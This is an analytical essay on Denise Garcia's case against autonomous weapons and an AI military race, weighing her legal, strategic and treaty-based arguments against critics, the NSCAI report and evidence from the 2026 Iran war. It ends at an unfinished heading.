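# Denise Garcia on the AI military race and the governance of autonomous weapons

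## Who Denise Garcia is and why she opposes machines that decide to kill

An autonomous weapon system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Over the same period, Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, has argued for a treaty to prohibit them. Her book *The AI Military Race* (2023) extends the argument to military artificial intelligence in general. According to Northeastern University's summary, it proposes "inclusive and humane ways to forge cooperation" in this area. The case against machines that decide to kill is older than the book, and much of the book's programme depends on it.

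Garcia, who is Brazilian, earned her doctorate in Geneva and came to Northeastern University in 2006 after three years at Harvard, according to her Forum on the Arms Trade profile. She is now a full professor and a founding faculty member of the university's robotics institute. From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group that published reports and addressed delegates in Geneva. Her Northeastern faculty page still lists her as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists, lawyers and philosophers founded in 2009. ICRAC's own newer list gives that title to four other people and includes her as a member without a title, so she almost certainly no longer holds the post. The Hague think tank HCSS lists her as a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the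 Military.

In May 2014 she published *The Case Against Killer Robots* in Foreign Affairs. Its opening, which the blog Afflictor reproduces, describes a guard robot on South Korea's border with the North that can detect body heat and fire without an operator, and the Israeli Harop, an armed drone then in development that could loiter for hours and pick its own target. In *Killer Robots: Why the US Should Lead the Ban* (2015), she warned that such weapons would spread to hostile armed groups and tyrants. She made the full legal argument in *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (2016) and has added to it, notably in a 2024 article on algorithms and in *AI in military decision-making* (2025), a chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation.

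### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Many discussions start from a definition that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012: an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Anderson and Waxman, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, 2017). The Red Cross wording that Bode and colleagues (2023) use is almost the same. ICRAC's definition, which Garcia quotes in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), differs in one important respect: the weapon selects targets and applies force "without meaningful human control". Israel's Iron Dome, an anti-missile battery that can work out by itself when to launch an interceptor, is at least close to being an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Under ICRAC's, whether it counts as one depends on what its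 crew can understand and stop. iPRAW, the international panel on which Garcia sat, also preferred this approach and urged delegates to concentrate on human control instead of on definitions of autonomy.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon on either wording, because an operator chooses each target. Nor is a decision support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a commander, who formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out, however, that the same type of software can control a weapon or merely support a targeting decision, so the difference is whether a person or the software takes the last step. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military debates, asks researchers and policy-makers to specify which systems they mean. The advice is relevant to Garcia's work because her early articles concern weapons that fire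 by themselves, while her latest chapter is largely about decision support systems.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the British organisation Article 36. In *Killer Robots: Toward the Loss of Humanity* (2015), Garcia breaks it into three conditions. The people planning an attack must have full knowledge of the target area and the mission's aims, a human being must deliberate before any lethal action, and those who weighed the information must answer for the result. She does not say how much deliberation is enough. Anderson and Waxman describe a range of arrangements in which an operator must approve each shot, an operator can only veto shots, or the machine requests permission only when it detects civilians. They expect the United States to declare that its weapons already meet the standard and campaigners to insist that no autonomous weapon ever could. In 2025 Garcia listed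 the phrase's meaning among the unresolved questions of the Geneva talks.

### The objection in law

Garcia opposes letting machines decide to kill people, but she does not object to military robots as such. In the 2015 essay, she welcomes their use for reconnaissance, mine clearance and disaster relief, and assumes that wars will involve more of them. Earlier weapons treaties named a category of weapon, usually because of the harm it did. The ban she proposed in 2016 would instead forbid delegating the authority to kill to any kind of machine.

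The 2016 article covers five branches of international law, which do not carry equal weight. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions. Garcia considers proportionality "probably unworkable" for a machine because it requires subjective judgement in changing circumstances. States must also review new weapons for legality, but only a handful do so regularly, and the 2017 essay adds that the reviews are not transparent.

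Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, but Garcia expects governments to use the same machines outside it, above all in law enforcement. Human rights law governs there, and because of the right to life, a state can rarely kill lawfully. The law on the use of force governs how states treat one another, and allows them to fight only in self-defence or with the authority of the UN Security Council. Garcia worries that a government will find it easier to start a fight if it puts none of its own soldiers at risk.

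Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Garcia argues that if nobody can say who decided to kill, the killing cannot be attributed to a state, which creates a "responsibility vacuum". The law of the commons, which covers the high seas, Antarctica, the atmosphere and outer space, is the least relevant to autonomous weapons. She applies it almost entirely to cyberspace, the article's other subject, and the case against autonomous weapons does not depend on it.

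Garcia treats the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions, as a fallback for these branches. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in war where no fuller rule exists yet. Garcia argues that this covers a weapon that breaks no particular rule. Three pages later, however, the article inconsistently gives the same name to the bans on unnecessary suffering and superfluous injury, which are separate rules that protect soldiers from needlessly cruel wounds. Only the first account supports her argument, and it leaves open how to establish what the public conscience dictates.

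In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Garcia (2024) also objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data. A sensor registers heat, shape or movement, and software compares the reading with a stored pattern; the guard robot that detects body heat is a simple case. She calls instructions to kill whatever fits the pattern "immoral codes". She told Northeastern Global News, "When humans are reduced to data, then human dignity will dissipate." A gunner firing at map coordinates also treats people as data, so her objection must rest on the missing human choice and not on the data alone. The 2024 article further argues that humanitarian law developed to regulate hardware and is inadequate for weapons made of software. This is hard to reconcile with her 2016 position that humanitarian law applies because of a weapon's effects, not its nature.

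### A misidentified truck

A hypothetical case makes the responsibility gap easier to judge. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. The commander sets it to attack military trucks on one stretch of road. Forty minutes later, the software matches a farmer's covered truck to the profile of a troop carrier, and the munition kills the family inside without any operator having seen the image.

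The programmer trained the recognition software years earlier. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a programmer who tested the software in good faith had none. Anderson and Waxman say that negligence in design might be gross enough for criminal penalties, but concede that a design defect is a different kind of wrong from a war crime. The family would have to sue the manufacturer in civil court, where they would probably get little. According to a 2016 article in The Conversation, the United States gives most weapons makers immunity and sets a high bar for proving a product defective, and foreign victims are unlikely to have the money or the access to sue.

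That leaves the commander as the most likely defendant. Launching the munition over a market town, or ignoring a warning that it confused farm trucks with troop carriers, could well be criminal. But the law judges commanders on the information they had at the time, and if reports showed the road clear of civilians and the weapon had passed its tests, this commander acted reasonably. Once investigators know that the munition belonged to the state's armed forces, attributing the strike to the state is not difficult, and the state can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty. The family would still need to show a breach, and an honest mistake after proper precautions may not be one.

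The responsibility gap mainly concerns individuals, and it is widest where everyone behaved reasonably and the software failed in a way nobody foresaw. Garcia does not separate this from the responsibility of the state, where the gap is much smaller unless the attacker can stay anonymous. If a pilot had mistaken the truck for a troop carrier in good faith, probably nobody would go to prison either, but a court could examine the pilot's judgement. When the software makes the mistake, there is no such human judgement to examine, which is a real loss, though a narrower one than a general vacuum of responsibility.

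### The case that existing law is enough

Anderson and Waxman think much of the debate began from the mistaken belief that no existing law covers autonomous weapons. Under existing law, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering, or has effects that nobody can control, as a virus would. In their view, autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful on any of these grounds, so its legality otherwise depends on how it is used. Aircraft fighting each other over the open ocean raise hardly any concern about civilians, while fighting in a crowded city raises problems that programmers may never solve. A weapon that cannot weigh proportionality could still be lawful if its operators set it to hold fire whenever it detects a civilian. A commander also still has to decide whether to use a particular weapon in a particular place.

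Anderson and Waxman also argue that humanitarian concerns could favor autonomous weapons. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, panic and revenge, and because human senses are limited. A machine has no comrades to avenge or life of its own to protect. Faster strikes can also help, because civilians have less time to come into range after a target is identified. If these machines did kill fewer people, more people would die under a rule that a human must always decide, or must always be there to blame. They add that humanitarian law has had more effect through pressure on the warring parties as a whole than through criminal trials. Garcia, quoting a UN rapporteur, had warned against "taking humanity out of the loop", but Anderson and Waxman think the legal principle of humanity is about protecting people caught up in war by whatever means protects them best.

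Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer, is partly on this side. The title of his 2014 article lists "advantages" before open technical questions and legal issues to be clarified, and Garcia cites the article when she says the law may still need strengthening. The philosophers Simpson and Müller go further in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that killer robots are morally permissible and that responsibility is not the crucial question. Even Robert Sparrow, a co-founder of ICRAC, grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is "stronger than critics have typically acknowledged", though he also defends the intuition that something about it remains wrong.

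### How far her reply succeeds

Some of Garcia's objections are practical. She wrote in 2015 that nobody had demonstrated a machine that could fully comply with the law of war. She also argued that if scrupulous armies build one, less scrupulous ones will get it too, and that software fails, so it may classify a child pointing a toy as a kneeling soldier with a gun. These are good reasons for caution but weaker ones for a permanent ban, since someone might yet demonstrate a compliant machine, and proliferation is also an argument against piloted drones. Her claim that nobody can program robots with moral discernment is a forecast, as is her critics' hope that such weapons will kill fewer civilians. The political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that both camps offered more speculation than facts, and that many of their claims "simply cannot be evaluated empirically".

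Garcia's legal answer does not depend on how accurate the weapons become, and it works against the claim that humanitarian law is enough. She holds that even a weapon that obeyed humanitarian law perfectly would still "disrespect other rules of international law". For example, a state could send an accurate version of the same munition across a border to kill a suspect in a country at peace. Even if it killed only him, the killing may still violate the right to life and the ban on the use of force. Anderson and Waxman mention human rights law only in passing and have little to say about such a case.

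It does not show that the weapon itself is unlawful, only that the mission is. A piloted drone on the same mission would break the same rules, and Garcia accepts that there is "nothing inherently illegal" in the use of drones. To justify banning the weapon, she needs either the Martens Clause, whose test is uncertain, or the prediction that autonomy will make such missions more common. She also can't easily claim that existing law already forbids autonomous weapons, because the article concludes that current law is "not enough" and calls for a treaty. Anderson and Waxman agree that a ban would be new law. They disagree with Garcia about whether to make that law before the harm occurs, which is what she means by preventive security governance.

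Garcia also objects on moral grounds. In the 2015 essay, she allows that machines might one day comply with the law ("Perhaps they will"), but says that even this would not be good enough, because moral judgement is a human trait. Anderson and Waxman admit that such a principle is hard to argue with, since one either accepts it or does not, but they would set it aside if machines clearly killed fewer people. The 2025 chapter suggests how important the principle is to Garcia. She now concedes that military AI could bring faster responses and fewer casualties, and she is writing largely about decision support systems, where a commander formally decides and a court would have someone to try. She still objects, because people over-rely on the machine's output and cannot see the reasoning behind it. A commander who approves a target within seconds on that basis is formally accountable, but has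 exercised little of the human judgement on which Garcia thinks accountability depends.

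## The 2021 American call to compete in military AI, and her case against a race

In her early articles, Garcia argued against autonomous weapons mainly on legal and moral grounds. When a US government commission urged the country in 2021 to compete harder in military AI, she responded with the strategic argument that a race would make every country less safe, including the one leading it.

### What the commission recommended

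Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Its 15 members came from government, universities and companies such as Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led it with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, published in March 2021, urged the government to field AI systems at once and invest "substantially more resources" in AI. The commission thought the government was neither organising nor spending enough to win. Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act.

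NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's full report, held that a well-designed and tested autonomous weapon can comply with humanitarian law as long as a human commander or operator authorises its use. The weapon can then complete the remaining steps of an attack by itself, though it should require human approval more often in a city than under water or in space. The commission also argued that better recognition software might prevent some harm to civilians. It cited a study of Afghanistan which found that about half of the incidents where US forces harmed civilians began with a misidentified target.

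It opposed a global ban for three reasons. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need to read the code inside other countries' weapons at short notice, and no government would let them. Finally, Russia and China would probably sign and then cheat, so a ban would restrain only the countries that complied with it.

The commission warned that rivalry could push states to field untested systems, that designers might favour quick reactions over human oversight, and that faster warfare would leave less time to calm a crisis. It therefore wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to press Russia and China to do the same, and to discuss the dangers of military AI with both. It also called for common standards among allies and for research into verification. Garcia mentions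 none of these proposals in her first reply.

### Garcia's reply

In *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, Garcia (2021) accused the commission of reviving the "failed and monstrously expensive strategy" of the Cold War. She wrote that the same ideas about racing an adversary had produced 70,000 nuclear weapons, most of them so useless that their owners later dismantled them, leaving 13,410. She repeated the argument in Nature six weeks later, in *Stop the emerging AI cold war* (2021), but put the remaining stock at 13,100. The comparison shows that rivals can build far more than they need. It is less helpful on how to stop a race, because governments can count warheads and agree on a limit, but a military can copy software without anyone noticing.

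She also objected to the cost of a race. The pandemic had cost the world economy $10 trillion. The Toda Peace Institute's *Stop the Emerging AI Cold War* (2021), a summary of the Nature essay, reports that climate disasters displaced almost a million people in the United States in 2019. China is just as exposed to global warming, and Garcia hoped this shared risk would lead the two countries to cooperate.

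Garcia also argued that military uses of AI, such as drones and computer night vision, can spread much more easily than nuclear arms because AI is already everywhere in civilian life. Later evidence from Ukraine supports her point. In 2026 Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said at a panel that investigators had found commercial parts from Europe, China and the United States in attack drones that crashed in Ukraine. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment added that factories in Shenzhen sell drone components to both Ukrainians and Russians (both quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*). But easy spread also makes a ban harder to enforce, and the commission had cited it to argue that makeshift weapons would be hard to control through regulation alone.

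Garcia drew scientific authority from a 2015 open letter signed by about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers and more than 26,000 other people. The signatories wrote that most AI researchers do not want to turn their work into weapons, and compared them to the many chemists and biologists who feel the same about theirs. They called a military AI arms race "a bad idea" and wanted to prevent it with a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their demand was narrower than Garcia's. A researcher could sign the letter and still support defensive systems, or software that recommends targets to a commander, both of which the commission wanted the Pentagon to adopt faster.

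### The 2019 comparison of countries

Before the commission reported, Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, had named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors in autonomous weapons. They looked at each one's defence spending, record with advanced military hardware, attempts to build autonomous weapons, and expertise in AI software, using indicators such as patents, publications and the number of skilled researchers.

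The United States came first, with a larger defence budget than the other four combined and the most AI companies. China had published twice as many AI papers as the United States between 2011 and 2015, but had only about a fifth as many top researchers. Russia had a much smaller AI budget, but wanted 30 percent of its combat power to be partly or fully autonomous by 2030. South Korea led in sentry guns. Its Super aEgis II, a turret that can find, track and attack targets by itself, had buyers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Haner and Garcia thought the European Union might overtake the others if its members pooled their expertise. But the members disagreed. France and Germany were developing autonomous military systems, while Austria had joined the campaign for a ban.

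The comparison describes the situation in 2019. Britain, one of the European developers, has since left the European Union. More importantly, the comparison omitted Israel, Ukraine and Iran, which have all been central to the recent wars in which armies have used AI or cheap drones on a large scale. Budgets and patents poorly predicted which countries would use such systems first, probably because a country at war has much stronger reasons to try them. A ranking of capacity also does not show that the countries were arming in response to one another, which is what "race" implies.

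### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst now at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race." He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of the pressure between them. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent. An outside estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later podcast for the Carnegie Council, Scharre gave the share as about 1 percent and again said this was not an arms race.

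He is right by this definition, but it suits hardware such as battleships better than software. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in 2020, total defence spending would have grown by less than one percentage point, so an AI race would barely show up in this test. The figures weaken Garcia's complaint about cost more. Five billion dollars is very little compared with the $10 trillion cost of the pandemic, and cancelling all of that research would not have paid for much climate protection. Her argument has to be about what a full race would eventually cost.

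Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which a state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals less secure, and they respond in kind. He and Garcia largely agree on the dangers. He fears that armies will automate to keep up with one another until war moves too fast for people to control, and that they will skip tests. His example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

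In practice, they differ over language. Scharre advises governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race", because a rival who believes there is one has a reason to cut corners. The advice applies to campaigners too, since warning of a race in order to stop it may help convince others that it has begun. Both the 2015 letter and Garcia's own titles use the phrase or something close to it.

Her other term, "cold war", suggests two opposing sides. Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, looked for them among companies that had registered at least two AI patents internationally in 2019. They added up the companies' patents and market values by region. The United States was far ahead of everyone else put together. China and the European Union had similar numbers of patents, and the rest of the world had more than both combined.

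We can learn little about armies from this. Bryson and Malikova were concerned with people who invoke a cold war to argue against European regulation of technology companies. They concede that they have not disproved a new cold war, and patents from 2019 are a weak guide to military power in 2026. Still, their finding fits the five competitors in Garcia's 2019 article better than it fits the title of her Nature article. If many countries can build these weapons, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

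### How a race could turn into a war

Garcia describes the danger most fully in her chapter on military decision-making in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. States keep their AI capabilities secret, so their rivals assume the worst. Each side then deploys systems before testing them properly. The systems speed up operations and leave commanders less time to think. When a system makes a mistake, the other side may react before anyone has understood it.

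Suppose two nuclear-armed states both claim the same strait. Neither knows what the other's software can do, so each prepares for the most capable version it can imagine. When one hears a rumour that its rival has a faster system, it puts its own into service with half the tests unfinished. One night a large fishing fleet sails in a formation that wasn't in the training data, and the software reports that a missile attack has begun. The duty officers have a few minutes and no way to check how it reached that conclusion. They move their launchers forward as a precaution. The other side's software detects the launchers and recommends destroying them before they can fire.

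Nobody in this scenario wants a war, and a human approves every step. The danger is greatest if nuclear forces become involved. Deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government may fire first if it believes the other's AI can locate its hidden missiles, or if an AI-assisted early warning system raises a false alarm. The commission's proposed pledge that only humans authorise nuclear use would not prevent this, because in Garcia's account the human who gives the order is acting on bad information. The commission wanted AI to assist with early warning, hoping that comparing several sensors would eliminate false alarms.

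### The evidence from the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran in late February 2026 and struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel, about three months into the war, Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the main system, Maven, which draws on about 170 sources of information and now includes Anthropic's language model, Claude. The US commander in the region says humans make the final decision on every strike, so in this role Maven is a decision support system, not an autonomous weapon.

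There is now some evidence that rivals do assume the worst. Shanahan said that in unofficial talks, his Chinese counterparts hear constantly about American AI in Iran and assume that the United States will use it everywhere, even in nuclear command, whatever American officials tell them. However, they were alarmed by publicity, whereas Garcia emphasises secrecy. The commission had reasoned similarly about its rivals in 2021, when it inferred from Russian and Chinese secrecy that their testing was probably poor.

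The evidence on premature deployment is less complete. Shanahan was not convinced that anyone had independently evaluated the newest language models before the military used them in combat, and he criticised a January 2026 Pentagon strategy for favouring speed at all costs. This supports Garcia's concern about testing but does not establish that competition with China caused any premature deployment, since commanders in any war want new tools quickly.

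Her warning about shrinking decision time has held up best. American forces carried out about a thousand strikes on the first day, which Feldstein estimated left roughly seventy seconds for each decision. His figure assumes that one team handled the targets one at a time and that planners had not vetted many of them before the war, though they usually do. Even so, the 13,000 strikes over 38 days averaged about one every four minutes. Shanahan worried that officers under pressure for ever more targets would end up "rubber-stamping" them.

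On the first day a strike also hit a school in Minab. Shanahan, who stressed that he had few facts, thought the cause was human error. In his view, an old database listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and nobody noticed that a school had moved in. He suggested that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing the entry with newer public maps. Feldstein replied that whoever made the error, the reviewers had little time to ask how old the information was. The case supports Garcia's point about haste, but it is weak evidence against AI itself. No error rate for the Iran strikes is public, so nobody outside the military can tell whether Maven makes more mistakes than human analysts would.

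The later steps of her argument remain conjecture. None of the panellists described a case in which one side's software misread the other's and set off an escalation. Iran deliberately widened the war by attacking hotels, oil and gas facilities and an Amazon data centre in neighbouring countries. It mostly used cheap, preprogrammed drones that had no AI as far as Shanahan could tell. Her warning of a nuclear catastrophe rests on how AI systems behave in general. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same technical point as Garcia, that trained software is unreliable in conditions unlike its training data, while accepting a "serious case" for military autonomy. This unreliability makes a false alarm plausible but doesn't show how likely one is.

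### The risk of holding back

The commission's best argument is that a country which holds back alone may suffer for it. In 2016, Work asked how the United States should respond if rivals let machines decide and the machines are faster "even if they're bad". A navy that waits for human approval could lose its ships to one that does not. Garcia's account of the race strengthens this worry, because secrecy also prevents a cautious state from knowing whether its rivals are cautious too.

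She answers that she wants a treaty that binds everyone, with the United States leading the effort. This avoids the charge of one-sided restraint only if other countries comply, and her two 2021 essays give no method for checking compliance. Scharre instead proposes that the United States keep competing while it tests its systems thoroughly, publishes some of its procedures and seeks limited agreements with its rivals. His approach is easier to begin because much of it doesn't need other countries' consent, but it leaves the pressure to go faster in place.

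NSCAI also weakened its own objection by recommending that states promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, even though it admitted that nobody could verify such a promise. Its reason was that states that trust each other's promises have less reason to build dangerous systems themselves. If an unverifiable promise can be useful there, the lack of verification cannot by itself rule out a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the commission's favour, verification matters more for autonomous weapons. Most governments would keep the nuclear promise without inspectors because hardly any want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. But many do want a weapon that shoots first, and a treaty against it would have to hold even when cheating might win a battle.

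## The treaties she takes as models for governing military AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would require states to give up something useful without much assurance that their rivals had done the same. Garcia's main reason for thinking they might agree is that states have made comparable agreements before. Her precedents in *The AI Military Race* include those on the ozone layer, the oceans, the polar regions, outer space, nuclear tests, and nuclear and chemical weapons.

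### From prevention to the common good

Garcia's proposal began with her 2016 article, which called for "preventive security governance". She argued that where a weapon has no rules, or only vague ones, states should agree on specific global rules, based on existing international law, before the weapon harms civilians. She admitted that "history works against preventive norm making". Campaigners usually need evidence of harm to move governments, and a future weapon has not yet harmed anyone. She also observed that scholars had developed the idea of prevention much further for the environment than for security, which may be why an environmental treaty became one of her main models.

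One of the three concepts the book adds is common good governance. In a passage that Allison Pytlak quotes in Global Policy's *Book Review*, Garcia writes that it arises from "the combined efforts of multiple governments and other entities" to create global public goods for all peoples. A public good is something nobody can be shut out of, such as clean air. Garcia told Northeastern Global News that a framework for AI, with agreed rules on its military use, should be one of these goods. Public goods attract free riders, who benefit without contributing, and when the good is a set of rules on weapons, free riders also gain a military advantage.

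Transnational networked cooperation is her name for the way scientists, campaigners, international bodies and states produce such governance together. She sets five conditions for it:

- authoritative knowledge about the problem
- precautionary frameworks, which let governments act before the proof is complete
- epistemic communities, the networks of experts who guide governments on technical questions
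- advocacy networks that work across borders
- cooperation that promotes a sense of urgency

In 2016 she counted the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as an epistemic community. The book's list separates experts from campaigners. This is an improvement because governments have reason to trust advisers more if they did not choose their conclusion in advance.

Her third concept, humanity's security, means that people in one country are safe only if people everywhere else are. Garcia (2021), in *Warming to a New Definition and Call for Global Action*, derives it from national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects the individual. She cites climate change and the pandemic as evidence. Climate-related disasters displaced 24 million people in 2019, while armed conflict displaced 7 million, and "no military, not even the mightiest, could contain the virus". The concept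 suits these cases because hardly anyone gains when a virus spreads. With weapons, however, a government may believe that it protects its own people by endangering others. Garcia has to answer that the others will respond in kind, so the concept depends on her argument about a race.

### The three pillars

In the book's concluding chapter, *A global framework to govern military AI*, Garcia (2023) builds her proposal on three pillars. One is an emerging norm that AI is for peaceful use, which includes a human-centred approach that considers future generations, treating AI as a global common, and a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Another is a framework for assessing risks, above all global instability, and taking precautions against them. The last is a set of lessons from earlier cooperation on shared spaces, such as the oceans, and on regulating warfare.

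The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons is the most concrete part of Garcia's approach, and it doesn't require AI to be a common. Her treatment of AI as a common is the least convincing part, even by her own definition. *Protecting the Planet's Commons* (Garcia 2021) defines a common as an area where no state may claim jurisdiction, everyone shares the benefits, and nobody may place weapons. AI meets none of these conditions. Companies own the leading systems, governments regulate them under national law, and armies already use them. In her 2025 chapter on military decision-making, Garcia writes that private companies "control the development and deployment of AI".

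In discussing precaution in her 2021 paper on the commons, Garcia asks how serious the possible harm must be, how uncertain the science is, and who has to prove the case. She puts the burden of proof on those who oppose the activity, which must be a slip, because the precautionary principle normally puts it on those who want to go ahead. In her 2016 article she followed the usual principle, writing that "shifting the burden of military utility is key". This would require armies to show that they need a weapon before victims have to show that it hurt them. In 2025 she reported that states still had no shared framework for judging the risks of military AI.

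### The ozone treaty

States adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the UN's weather agency. The protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. At first, industrial countries only had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but later amendments required them to stop.

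Garcia gives five reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success. Governments acted before the science was conclusive. The United States championed the treaty, along with a few European countries. A fund and flexible deadlines made it easier for states to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. The text could accommodate new technology, and scientists continued to help implement it.

The Montreal Protocol only partly supports her point about precaution. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, so governments were responding to damage that had already begun. They still lacked proof of its cause, much of which came from aircraft measurements soon after the signing. The protocol is therefore a good example of acting under uncertainty, but a weaker one of acting before any harm occurs, which preventive security governance requires.

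Her list also includes little about substitutes, which made the treaty much cheaper to comply with. People could keep their refrigerators because chemical companies could sell other gases to put in them. One group of replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, doesn't damage the ozone layer but strongly warms the climate. States therefore adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to reduce those too, and it has 164 parties, according to WMO.

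The treaty also discouraged free riding by barring members from trading in the restricted chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Cheating is hard to hide because the gases spread through the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam insulation, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. They discovered this by measuring the air, without inspecting factories. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

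The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover by 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that the hole had grown to its largest size in ten years, but NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed the greater loss to weather and still considers the recovery on track. More lasting problems include space debris and emissions of feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products. Research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that these could delay recovery by up to a decade. WMO also warns that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).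 If the monitoring stations close, cheating on the treaty will be easier to hide.

### Blinding lasers, expanding bullets and balloons

The ban on blinding lasers is closer to Garcia's subject. States adopted it in October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they later began to discuss autonomous weapons. It prohibits states from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently or transferring them to anyone else, but not from developing or keeping them. It also exempts accidental blinding by lasers that armies use for other purposes, such as measuring distances or disabling an enemy's sensors.

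CCW states decide by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the protocol. More than 100 countries have joined it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They gave up little by joining, because soldiers had many other ways to stop an enemy, and armies kept their rangefinders, target markers and the weaker lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Military powers with highly trained pilots also had good reason to fear a cheap weapon that could end those pilots' careers.

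The protocol on blinding lasers provides for no inspections. A government could hide a few of these weapons, but using them widely would leave many soldiers with similar retinal burns, which doctors would notice. Cheating on the ozone treaty would also have detectable effects.

Garcia wrote in 2016 that states had banned two weapons pre-emptively, expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1998. The laser protocol entered into force in 1998, but states had agreed it in 1995. She is broadly right that the laser ban was pre-emptive, because no army had used such weapons on a large scale. However, a Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale in 1995, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people.

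She is wrong about the bullets. Expanding bullets flatten inside the body and cause larger wounds. British troops had fired them on India's north-west frontier, and a similar type in Sudan, before the Hague conference banned them in 1899. Britain opposed the ban and joined it only in 1907. The ban applied only to wars in which every party had accepted it, so it didn't protect the people Britain had been using the bullets against.

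The same conference did agree a largely pre-emptive ban that her count leaves out. It barred states from dropping explosives from balloons or similar new craft for five years, at a time when hardly anyone could do so effectively. By 1907 airships looked more promising, and several powers declined to sign a renewal, including Germany and France, which both bombed from the air in the First World War. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted, probably because armies never wanted those weapons nearly as much as they came to want aircraft. Their interest in autonomous weapons is closer to their interest in aircraft.

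### Her other precedents

Garcia credits the 1959 Antarctic Treaty with keeping the continent peaceful by forbidding military activity and making scientific research the main reason to be there. She calls territorial claims in Antarctica unlawful, though the treaty only froze the claims that seven countries had already made. She takes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, signed during the Cold War, as proof that hostile powers can agree. That treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, but not all weapons. In both places, states gave up options that few of them were using.

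The agreements against nuclear tests are a harder case, because the countries that negotiated them were testing. The 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force. Its seismic stations have nevertheless detected North Korea's underground explosions from thousands of kilometres away, but software gives off no comparable signal.

The Arctic is now a cautionary example, because regular meetings there did not protect cooperation from a war elsewhere. In August 2021 Garcia wrote that Russia "tends to behave honourably at the Arctic Council", the forum of the region's eight states, even if it misbehaves elsewhere. Seven months later, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven members suspended their work with it.

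### How autonomous weapons compare

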